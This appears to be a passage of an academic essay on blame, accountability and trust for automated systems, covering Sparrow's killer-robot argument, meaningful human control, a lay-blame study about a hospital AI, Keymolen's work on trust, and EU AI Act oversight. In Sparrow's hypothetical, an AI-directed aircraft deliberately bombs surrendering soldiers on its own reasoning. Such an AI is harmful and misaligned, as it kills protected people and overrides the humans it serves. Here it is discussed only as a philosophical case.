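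Blame can also fall on the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision. She argues that when a complex system fails, the media and the public tend to blame the nearest human, such as a pilot or a maintenance worker, even if that person had little control over it, and to spare the decision-makers higher up. The Therac-25 operator who ignored the messages would have been an obvious candidate for such blame.

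Noorman's account of practices explains how such blame arises, but it doesn't give a test of whether it is fair. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven came closer to such a test in 2018, when they proposed two conditions for *meaningful human control*, an idea from the debate on autonomous weapons.

The *tracking* condition requires a system to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts. Suppose a farmer uses a program to warn of nearby wolves. If the developers trained it on pictures of wolves in snow and huskies in towns, it may have learned to detect snow. It will then mistake a wolf in a town for a husky, failing to track the farmer's reason for using it. The relevant reasons can also be a designer's or a policymaker's.

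The *tracing* condition requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person who understood the system and its moral significance well enough to be fairly blamed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a drunk driver who is incapable at the moment of the crash but responsible for having drunk too much. Lauwaert and Oimann's epileptic driver is also responsible, for the same kind of reason.

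### Sparrow's objection

Suppose everyone in a negotiation agrees to blame the commander. Sparrow (2007) had already argued in *Killer Robots* that this could be unjust. He imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The AI has reasons for doing so, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human who did this would be charged with a war crime.

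Sparrow considers three candidates for blame. The programmers may have warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. If the weapon learns from experience, it can also make choices that the programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commander accepted a risk when he sent the weapon out, as he does when he fires artillery that may land off target, but shells don't choose their targets. Sparrow thinks that the more the weapon itself chooses, the less fair it is to hold the commander responsible for the choice.

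The machine can't bear the blame either, because punishment requires someone who can suffer. Sparrow compares it to a child soldier, who acts too independently for a commander to control but is not mature enough to be responsible.

In Sparrow's view, a war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, because people owe their enemies at least that much respect. With such a weapon, either nobody answers for the victims or an officer takes the blame for something he couldn't control, so Sparrow concludes that using it is wrong. He expects human approval of each attack to solve the problem only for a while, because combat will become too fast for it and the enemy will attack the communication links it depends on.

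In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, Johnson (2014) replies to both Matthias and Sparrow that a responsibility gap would require two decisions. People would have to release a machine that nobody can understand or control, and they would also have to accept that no human answers for it. They could do the first without the second. Johnson treats accountability as a relationship that people can set up for any technology, but she concedes that they might not do so if those who prefer an arrangement without human responsibility persuade enough others.

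Johnson's reply is a good answer to the claim that a responsibility gap is inevitable. It is a weaker answer to the charge of unfairness, because Sparrow never denied that an army could hold its officers responsible for a weapon. He reports that armed forces prefer this solution, and he thinks it may be unjust. Johnson cites strict liability as a precedent for responsibility without control, but its penalties are mostly financial, while a war crimes conviction condemns the person convicted.

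Agreeing on duties in advance helps more. Suppose an air force decides that its procurement office must test how the aircraft responds to surrendering troops, and that commanders may use it only where surrender is unlikely. The aircraft still bombs troops who are surrendering. If the head of procurement skipped the test, it is fair to give him some of the blame, because he knew his duty and could have done it. If everyone did their duty, the air force still owes an explanation, but it is hard to see who deserves blame. That would not satisfy Sparrow, who holds that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and what that person's reasons were.

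But his own conclusion suggests another answer. If it is wrong to deploy a weapon for which nobody can answer, then whoever decides to deploy it does wrong, and does so knowingly if the risk is well understood. That person may be guilty of recklessness rather than of murdering prisoners, but is still to blame. Nyholm (2018), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, likewise argues that because engineers and officers put a military robot on the battlefield, the question is which of them bears most responsibility.

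Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that someone of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance, like a person signing a blank cheque. Consent removes some of the unfairness, although a volunteer who couldn't have prevented the bombing still doesn't seem guilty of it. The requirement of high standing may be more useful, because responsibility otherwise tends to fall on junior people. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* ends with an example from a teacher of military ethics, who had seen the simulations that defence consultants use to test tactics. The simulations indirectly influence what the forces buy, but they contained no civilians. The consultants take essentially no responsibility for this, while a new lieutenant in his first battle is fully accountable.

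### Whom laypeople blame

*In the loop, out of sync*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, reports two experiments on how 780 laypeople assign blame under different forms of human control. Participants read about a hospital where an AI system called Astra misclassifies a patient, who dies as a result. They rated the responsibility of the nurse who operated Astra, the IT staff who designed it, the board that commissioned it and Astra itself.

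In the first experiment, with 260 participants, the nurse either had to approve Astra's decisions, could intervene when necessary, or had no part in them once the system was running. The ratings barely differed between approving and supervising, a distinction that lawyers and regulators emphasize. Removing the nurse from the decisions changed her rating by more than 1.39 standard deviations, a very large effect, presumably because she could no longer have caught the error. It changed the IT staff's and the board's ratings by more than 0.73 standard deviations. Astra's rating stayed about the same in all three conditions.

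The second experiment, with 520 participants, also varied whether the system met the tracking and tracing conditions. When it didn't, participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible. This effect, which the researchers call pronounced, accounts for only about 2% of the variation in the ratings of the IT staff and 3% for the board. The nurse's rating did not change detectably.

That last result resembles Elish's crumple zone, since participants blamed the people at the top more when the system was badly designed, but didn't blame the nurse any less. The experiments measure judgments of blame, however, and can't show whether she deserved it. If nobody gave her the means to understand Astra's limits, the tracing condition suggests that she deserved less. A hospital that based its rules on lay opinion could treat her unfairly, much as Sparrow feared for the commander.

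### Who takes part in the negotiation

If people negotiate who answers for a machine, the result depends a good deal on who takes part. Johnson's list of participants includes engineers, funders, regulators, manufacturers, the media and the public, and she notes that they differ in their power to influence the result. A nurse or a patient will usually have less power than a hospital board.

Noorman later turned to democratic control of AI, and in 2023 she published an article on the subject with the philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra. According to her profile at the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences, democratising AI means giving citizens, companies and public bodies access to it, making systems transparent and explainable, building social values into their design and use, and maintaining democratic oversight as they become more complex. Transparency would help with the second and third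 of Nissenbaum's barriers, since it is harder to blame the computer when outsiders can see who chose its settings, but it would not by itself give the nurse a vote on whether the hospital buys Astra.

Noorman returned to Johnson's ideas in *Computer Ethics Across Disciplines* (Noorman and Verdicchio, 2025), a volume edited with Mario Verdicchio, a researcher at the University of Bergamo. It collects essays by scholars who have engaged with Johnson's work, and many of the essays are about accountability for algorithms. The bookseller Akademibokhandeln's biographical note for the volume still lists Noorman at TILT. In their introduction, Noorman and Verdicchio call humans "the only (for now) full-fledged moral agents" and leave it to them to negotiate how to use computers ethically, including who is responsible when something goes wrong.

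## Trust in technology and the people behind it: Esther Keymolen's work, 2016 to 2026

Most people who depend on a machine have no part in the negotiations that Noorman describes. Hotel guests and benefits claimants, for example, use systems that strangers designed. Esther Keymolen, a philosopher of technology, studies why people trust such systems anyway, and what the companies and public bodies behind them must do to deserve that trust.

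Keymolen received her doctorate in Rotterdam in April 2016 and worked at Leiden University until 2018. She joined TILT as an assistant professor in October 2018, according to Tilburg University, and became a full professor in 2022. The Amsterdam Trust Summit's *ATS 2025* (2025) lists her as head of the institute.

### Acting as if one were sure

Her thesis, *Trust on the Line* (Keymolen, 2016), examines why people who read that spies and criminals exploit the internet still bank and shop online as before. Keymolen argues that to trust is to act "as if we are sure about our affairs" while knowing that we never will be. Nobody can see into the future or into another person's mind, and someone who tried to think through every possible outcome would never act. Trust makes this uncertainty bearable without removing it. She takes much of this from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann and the organisation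 scholar Guido Möllering.

A hotel owner who could control everything a guest did would not need to trust her. Trust therefore requires that the other person could act differently, and it always leaves the person who trusts open to harm.

Trustworthiness is a quality of the person or company being trusted, and trust can exist without it. People may trust a company that is careless with data because its app is well designed, or not trust a careful company because its app is clumsy.

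### What a heavy key ring does

Keymolen's account is based on technological mediation, the idea that technology shapes what people perceive, decide and do without determining it. In one example, which she takes from the French sociologist Bruno Latour, a hotel owner wants guests to leave their keys at the desk when they go out. Requests and signs have little effect, so he attaches a heavy weight to each key, and most guests then hand it in because it is a nuisance to carry. Guests can still walk off with the key, so the owner still has to trust them, but he depends less on their sense of duty. Plastic key cards later solved his problem without improving guests' behaviour, because a lost card costs so little that he no longer minds.

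Keymolen combines this with the German philosopher Helmuth Plessner's view that human beings are "artificial by nature". They must build the world they live in, and what they build influences them in ways they did not plan. Following the Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, she distinguishes degrees of influence. A website may force people to accept its terms before they can use it, a smart meter may persuade them to save energy, and Facebook's design may seduce them into sharing more widely than they otherwise would.

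A company that makes connected devices keeps this influence after the sale. The design of the bicycle settled long ago, but an app's maker can keep changing the app. When WhatsApp added blue ticks to show that someone had read a message, users protested, and the company let them switch the ticks off. If protest fails, users can only leave or accept the change.

This complicates Matthias's rule that the operator is in control as long as a machine works to specification, because the rule depends on the specification staying the same. If a company can rewrite the specification overnight, the company is in control. The user may be unable to foresee what her device will do next, but the company can still be blamed for it.

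The thesis analyses Airbnb and personalised advertising under four headings: *context*, *construction*, *curation* and *codification*. These are roughly the user's situation, how the technology works, the interests of the company that runs it, and the rules that apply, from legislation to terms of use.

### A phone that opens a hotel room

Keymolen turned a chapter of her thesis into an article, *Trust in the networked era* (Keymolen, 2018), while she was still at Leiden. Hilton announced in 2014 that guests would be able to use their phones as room keys. A guest downloads the hotel's app and chooses a room on a floor plan. On the day of arrival she receives her room number and an encrypted code, walks past the front desk, and holds her phone near the lock.

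That lock involves other companies and systems. ASSA ABLOY supplied the Starwood chain's locks, which communicate with the phone by short-range radio or Bluetooth. The phone also sends data on the guest's activities to the hotel's management software. Small Bluetooth transmitters in the building can track a guest who has installed the app and send her an offer when she passes the pool. In 2015, Hilton's privacy policy allowed the company to collect a guest's income, passport details and travel history, obtain more data from airlines and credit card companies, and share data with its business partners.

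The guest can check whether the door opens but not how secure the lock is, because the hotels and their suppliers keep the technical details secret. She can read the privacy policy, but few people do, and many who tried would not understand the legal language.

When hotels used metal keys, the owner had to trust the guest to return the key. Keymolen argues that the phone reverses these roles, because the hotel now knows a great deal about the guest, who has little idea what it does with the information. She adds that people can only trust if they know something is at stake, and she doubts that guests think about their data at all. On this view, the guest who trusts the hotel with her door is not also trusting it with her data. Keymolen was less strict in her thesis, where she accepted that people often realize they trusted someone only when that person lets them down.

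Keymolen did not interview guests, so her doubt about what they notice is an inference from the design of the apps. Her case also combines Hilton's privacy policy with Starwood's locks, so it shows what such a system can do, which may be more than any one hotel did.

### Whom the guest can hold to account

The article raises the question of accountability but does not trace a failure through to a complaint. If a guest's phone does not open the door at midnight, she goes down to the front desk, where someone can let her in and owes her an explanation.

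Suppose a thief opens the door with a copied digital key and takes her laptop. The hotel may blame the lock supplier, the supplier may blame the app, and both may point out that her password was easy to guess. This is the problem of many hands again. She can still complain to the hotel, with which she has a contract, but a full explanation would have to come from companies she has never dealt with.

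In a third case, the door works perfectly, but the hotel passes data about her movements around the building to a business partner, which uses it to decide what to sell her. EU data protection law entitles her to ask the hotel what it knows about her and who has received that information, but she has to suspect something before she would ask.

In the third case, the hotel guest knows where to find the hotel but doesn't know she has anything to complain about. This differs from the accountability gap that Koops and his co-authors described, in which the camera shop knew it had lost money but might not be able to find the person behind the software.

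Keymolen proposes interfaces that show users which companies they are dealing with and where their information goes. This would help a guest who wanted to know. However, someone who skips the privacy policy may have little reason to study a diagram of data flows.

### Officials who use algorithms

At Tilburg, Keymolen focused more on government. Tilburg University's *Esther Keymolen appointed Professor of Digital Technology Regulation* (2022) describes the task of her chair as studying how liability, accountability and responsibility take shape in practice. From 2023 to 2026 she served on a committee that advised the Dutch finance ministry on the risk models used in tax, customs and benefits.

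The legal scholar Karen Yeung had described a "New Public Analytics", in which governments use data analysis to inform or automate their decisions, and wanted to give lawyers the concepts to hold governments accountable for this. In her reply, *New Public Analytics* (Keymolen, 2023), Keymolen agrees that strong laws and supervision are necessary but doubts that they are enough. She gives the example of an app that let citizens report damaged roads. Fewer reports came from neighbourhoods with fewer smartphone users, and because officials relied on the app, they unintentionally let the roads there fall behind on maintenance.

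She therefore asks officials to develop two virtues. *Modesty* means remembering that data capture only part of reality and that some problems don't need a data-driven answer. *Boldness* means getting involved while a system is still being designed, treating its design as a political matter, and speaking up when it does harm. An official with both virtues would have asked which streets were missing from the app before it launched.

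This is sensible advice, but a resident with a broken road can't demand modesty from anyone, though she can demand an explanation if the law obliges the city to give one. Keymolen recognises part of the problem when she says that officials can practise these virtues only if they know how the system works and the law protects whistleblowers. She doesn't say who should be accountable when an official is neither modest nor bold.

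### The Red Button

From 2020 to 2024, Keymolen co-led a project on what public bodies remain responsible for when they exercise authority through blockchain, according to Tilburg University's *Blockchain in the network society*. A blockchain is a record that many computers keep jointly and nobody can easily alter. It appeals to governments partly because it promises control where people would otherwise have to trust each other.

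*After the announcement* (Meyers, Van Oirsouw and colleagues, 2023) follows one such plan, the Red Button. The CJIB, the Dutch agency that collects traffic fines, wanted an app that people in serious debt could use to signal that they could not pay and were seeking help from their municipality. They would then get a pause in payments, which lasted four months in the 2021 pilot. The researchers observed more than 50 online meetings and held 30 interviews while the CJIB, two municipalities and the technology company Ledger Leopard developed the app.

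The partners repeatedly said that there was "no personal data on the blockchain". The technology was meant to reduce the need for trust, but for this claim they trusted early advice from a law firm. The firm had looked at a protocol supplied by the technology company and confirmed only that the idea worked on paper. Most interviewees mistook this advice for a data protection impact assessment, a formal study of privacy risks, although the firm had said it was not one. The advice did not cover where the personal data were, if not on the blockchain. When the researchers asked about this, they often heard that it was a technical matter for later.

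In its initial design, the app also removed CJIB staff's discretion to grant or refuse a pause. Anyone who pressed the button would get one automatically, under terms that the CJIB and the municipality had agreed in advance. This helps a debtor whom an official might have refused. But if the app fails to register her request, no official has considered her case, and only the people who wrote the terms and the software can explain the failure.

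The project's second case, a subsidy scheme called the Energy Wallet, shows that protecting privacy can make accountability harder. If the government doesn't record who applied, it has no obvious way to formally tell a citizen whether she got the subsidy.

According to JADS's *1 Million for research into transparent blockchain applications in government*, the CJIB and Ledger Leopard were among the partners that helped fund the research. The researchers were therefore studying their own funders, though their findings are not flattering to either. The Red Button was not yet in use when they published, so they could not show what happened to debtors who relied on it.

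### How regulators picture people

In her inaugural lecture on 19 April 2024, Keymolen argued that regulation will never be effective unless it acknowledges that people are never entirely predictable, according to Tilburg University's summary, *Regulation of technology calls for a different view of humans*. Data protection law, for example, assumes a citizen who controls their own data, which she calls a fiction. People accept cookies without knowing what they have agreed to. Professionals are supposed to build fair systems, but fairness is hard to turn into a programming task. Civil servants who check whether an algorithm discriminates still have to deal with people who fit none of its categories.

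She wants regulators to protect this variability. They should keep trying to fit technology to people, but they should also prepare for the fit to fail by providing alternatives, checks and balances, and ways to stop using a system.

Her examples support the practical advice better than the claim about unpredictability. People predictably click "accept" without reading. Consent rules are flawed because they are written for careful readers, and a legislator could correct this without any theory of human creativity. Not all rules have this flaw. Compulsory insurance and strict liability exist because lawmakers expect people to make mistakes.

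### A human to watch the machine

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* explains that the overseers have to catch errors, discrimination and other dangerous outputs. As adopted in 2024, the Act was to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing this until December 2027 at the latest for most of them.

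The university's summary of the lecture mentions the AI Act but not Article 14, so this example extends Keymolen's argument to a case she does not discuss there. In a hypothetical benefits office, software flags applications as possible fraud, and an official has to review every flag. Nearly all the flags she checks in her first month are correct. By the third month she may be approving them at a glance, much as the Therac-25 operator learned to ignore error messages.

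The drafters foresaw this, and Article 14 requires the provider to build the system so that overseers can understand its limits, override or stop it, and remain aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. But being aware of this tendency does little to prevent it. Laux (2024), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, reports research suggesting that people are unreliable overseers who may lack competence or have the wrong incentives.

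Keymolen would advise the office to plan for cases where the official misses a false accusation. The office could let the claimant appeal to someone who has not seen the flag, keep paying her in the meantime, and decide beforehand how many such errors will lead it to switch the software off. Article 14 itself contains one such backup. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

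Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. Melanie Fink, a Leiden law professor who studies AI in border control and tax administration, regards a "human in the loop" as more a starting point than a solution, according to Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026). *From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight of judicial decision support systems* (2026), in Tilburg's research portal, argues that judges may lack full control over the AI systems they use and should not bear sole responsibility for them, and it proposes dedicated oversight bodies. (Keymolen has advised the Dutch judiciary on AI since May 2025.) Such bodies would make it harder to turn a single judge or official into what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. But unless the law specifies who must explain a decision to the claimant, they would also put more distance between her and whoever has to explain it.

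### Can anyone trust a machine?

Many philosophers would say that Keymolen's subject is reliance rather than trust. Annette Baier drew the standard distinction in 1986. Kant's neighbours could set their clocks by his daily habits. If he overslept, they might be disappointed but not betrayed, because they had merely relied on him. A lock can't betray anyone either. On this view, people can rely on machines but cannot trust them, and talk of "trustworthy AI" is a mistake that suits the companies selling AI.

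Keymolen gives her best answer in *Trustworthy tech companies* (Keymolen, 2024), where she asks what would make the company worthy of trust. A company consists of people as well as technology, and people can let a customer down. Bareis, in *The trustification of AI*, similarly separates the user's view of AI as a "quasi-other" from the network of programmers and platform owners behind it. So the hotel guest relies on the lock and trusts or distrusts the people who run it. Keymolen is not always careful to make this distinction, since in the hotel article she also writes that trust shifts to the key itself.

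She sets three conditions for a trustworthy company:

- It gives *assurances* through the product, before the user depends on it. The user should learn what the system was built for, what it should not be used for, and whose interests come first in a conflict. A smart doll that learns from a child might sound a warning whenever it acquires a new ability.
- It has *competence*, which includes ethical judgment as well as technical skill. Employees must remember, for instance, that a fraud detector will find more fraud among poor people if the company has more data about them.
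- It has *commitment*, meaning that it uses its competence for the people who count on it.

The last condition raises Baier's problem again. A good friend keeps a promise because someone is counting on her. Keymolen concedes that this motive rarely works for a global company, which is too far from its customers and answers first to its shareholders. Much of the motivation therefore has to come from legislation. One could reply that a company that behaves well because it fears a fine is only reliable, not trustworthy. This matters little for accountability, since a regulator can demand an explanation from a company whatever its motives.

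The charge that trust talk protects companies is more serious. Parviainen, in *Big Tech's Capitalization of AI Ethics*, describes a market in which large technology companies buy ethics and university laboratories supply it, and notes that critics see the promotion of trustworthy AI as a way to resist legislation. Stamboliev and Christiaens (2024), in *How empty is Trustworthy AI?*, examine the EU's own ethics guidelines against the background of similar fears. (Tim Christiaens works in Tilburg's philosophy department, outside TILT.)

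Keymolen accepts much of this. She suspects that many companies treat ethics as marketing, and she cites a survey of more than 160 sets of AI ethics guidelines in which only ten had proper means of enforcement. She thinks legislation alone is not enough either, because a company can publish a legally perfect privacy policy that treats its users unfairly. She wants ethical commitments that someone outside the company can enforce, such as a human rights assessment for algorithms, which the Dutch House of Representatives voted in 2022 to make mandatory. She admits that nobody has tested her three conditions empirically and that few companies would currently meet them.

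Her standard is therefore too demanding for companies to use easily in advertising, although they could still borrow its vocabulary. A mandatory assessment is harder to fake, provided that somebody reads it and doesn't repeat the Red Button partners' mistake of treating a lesser document as one.
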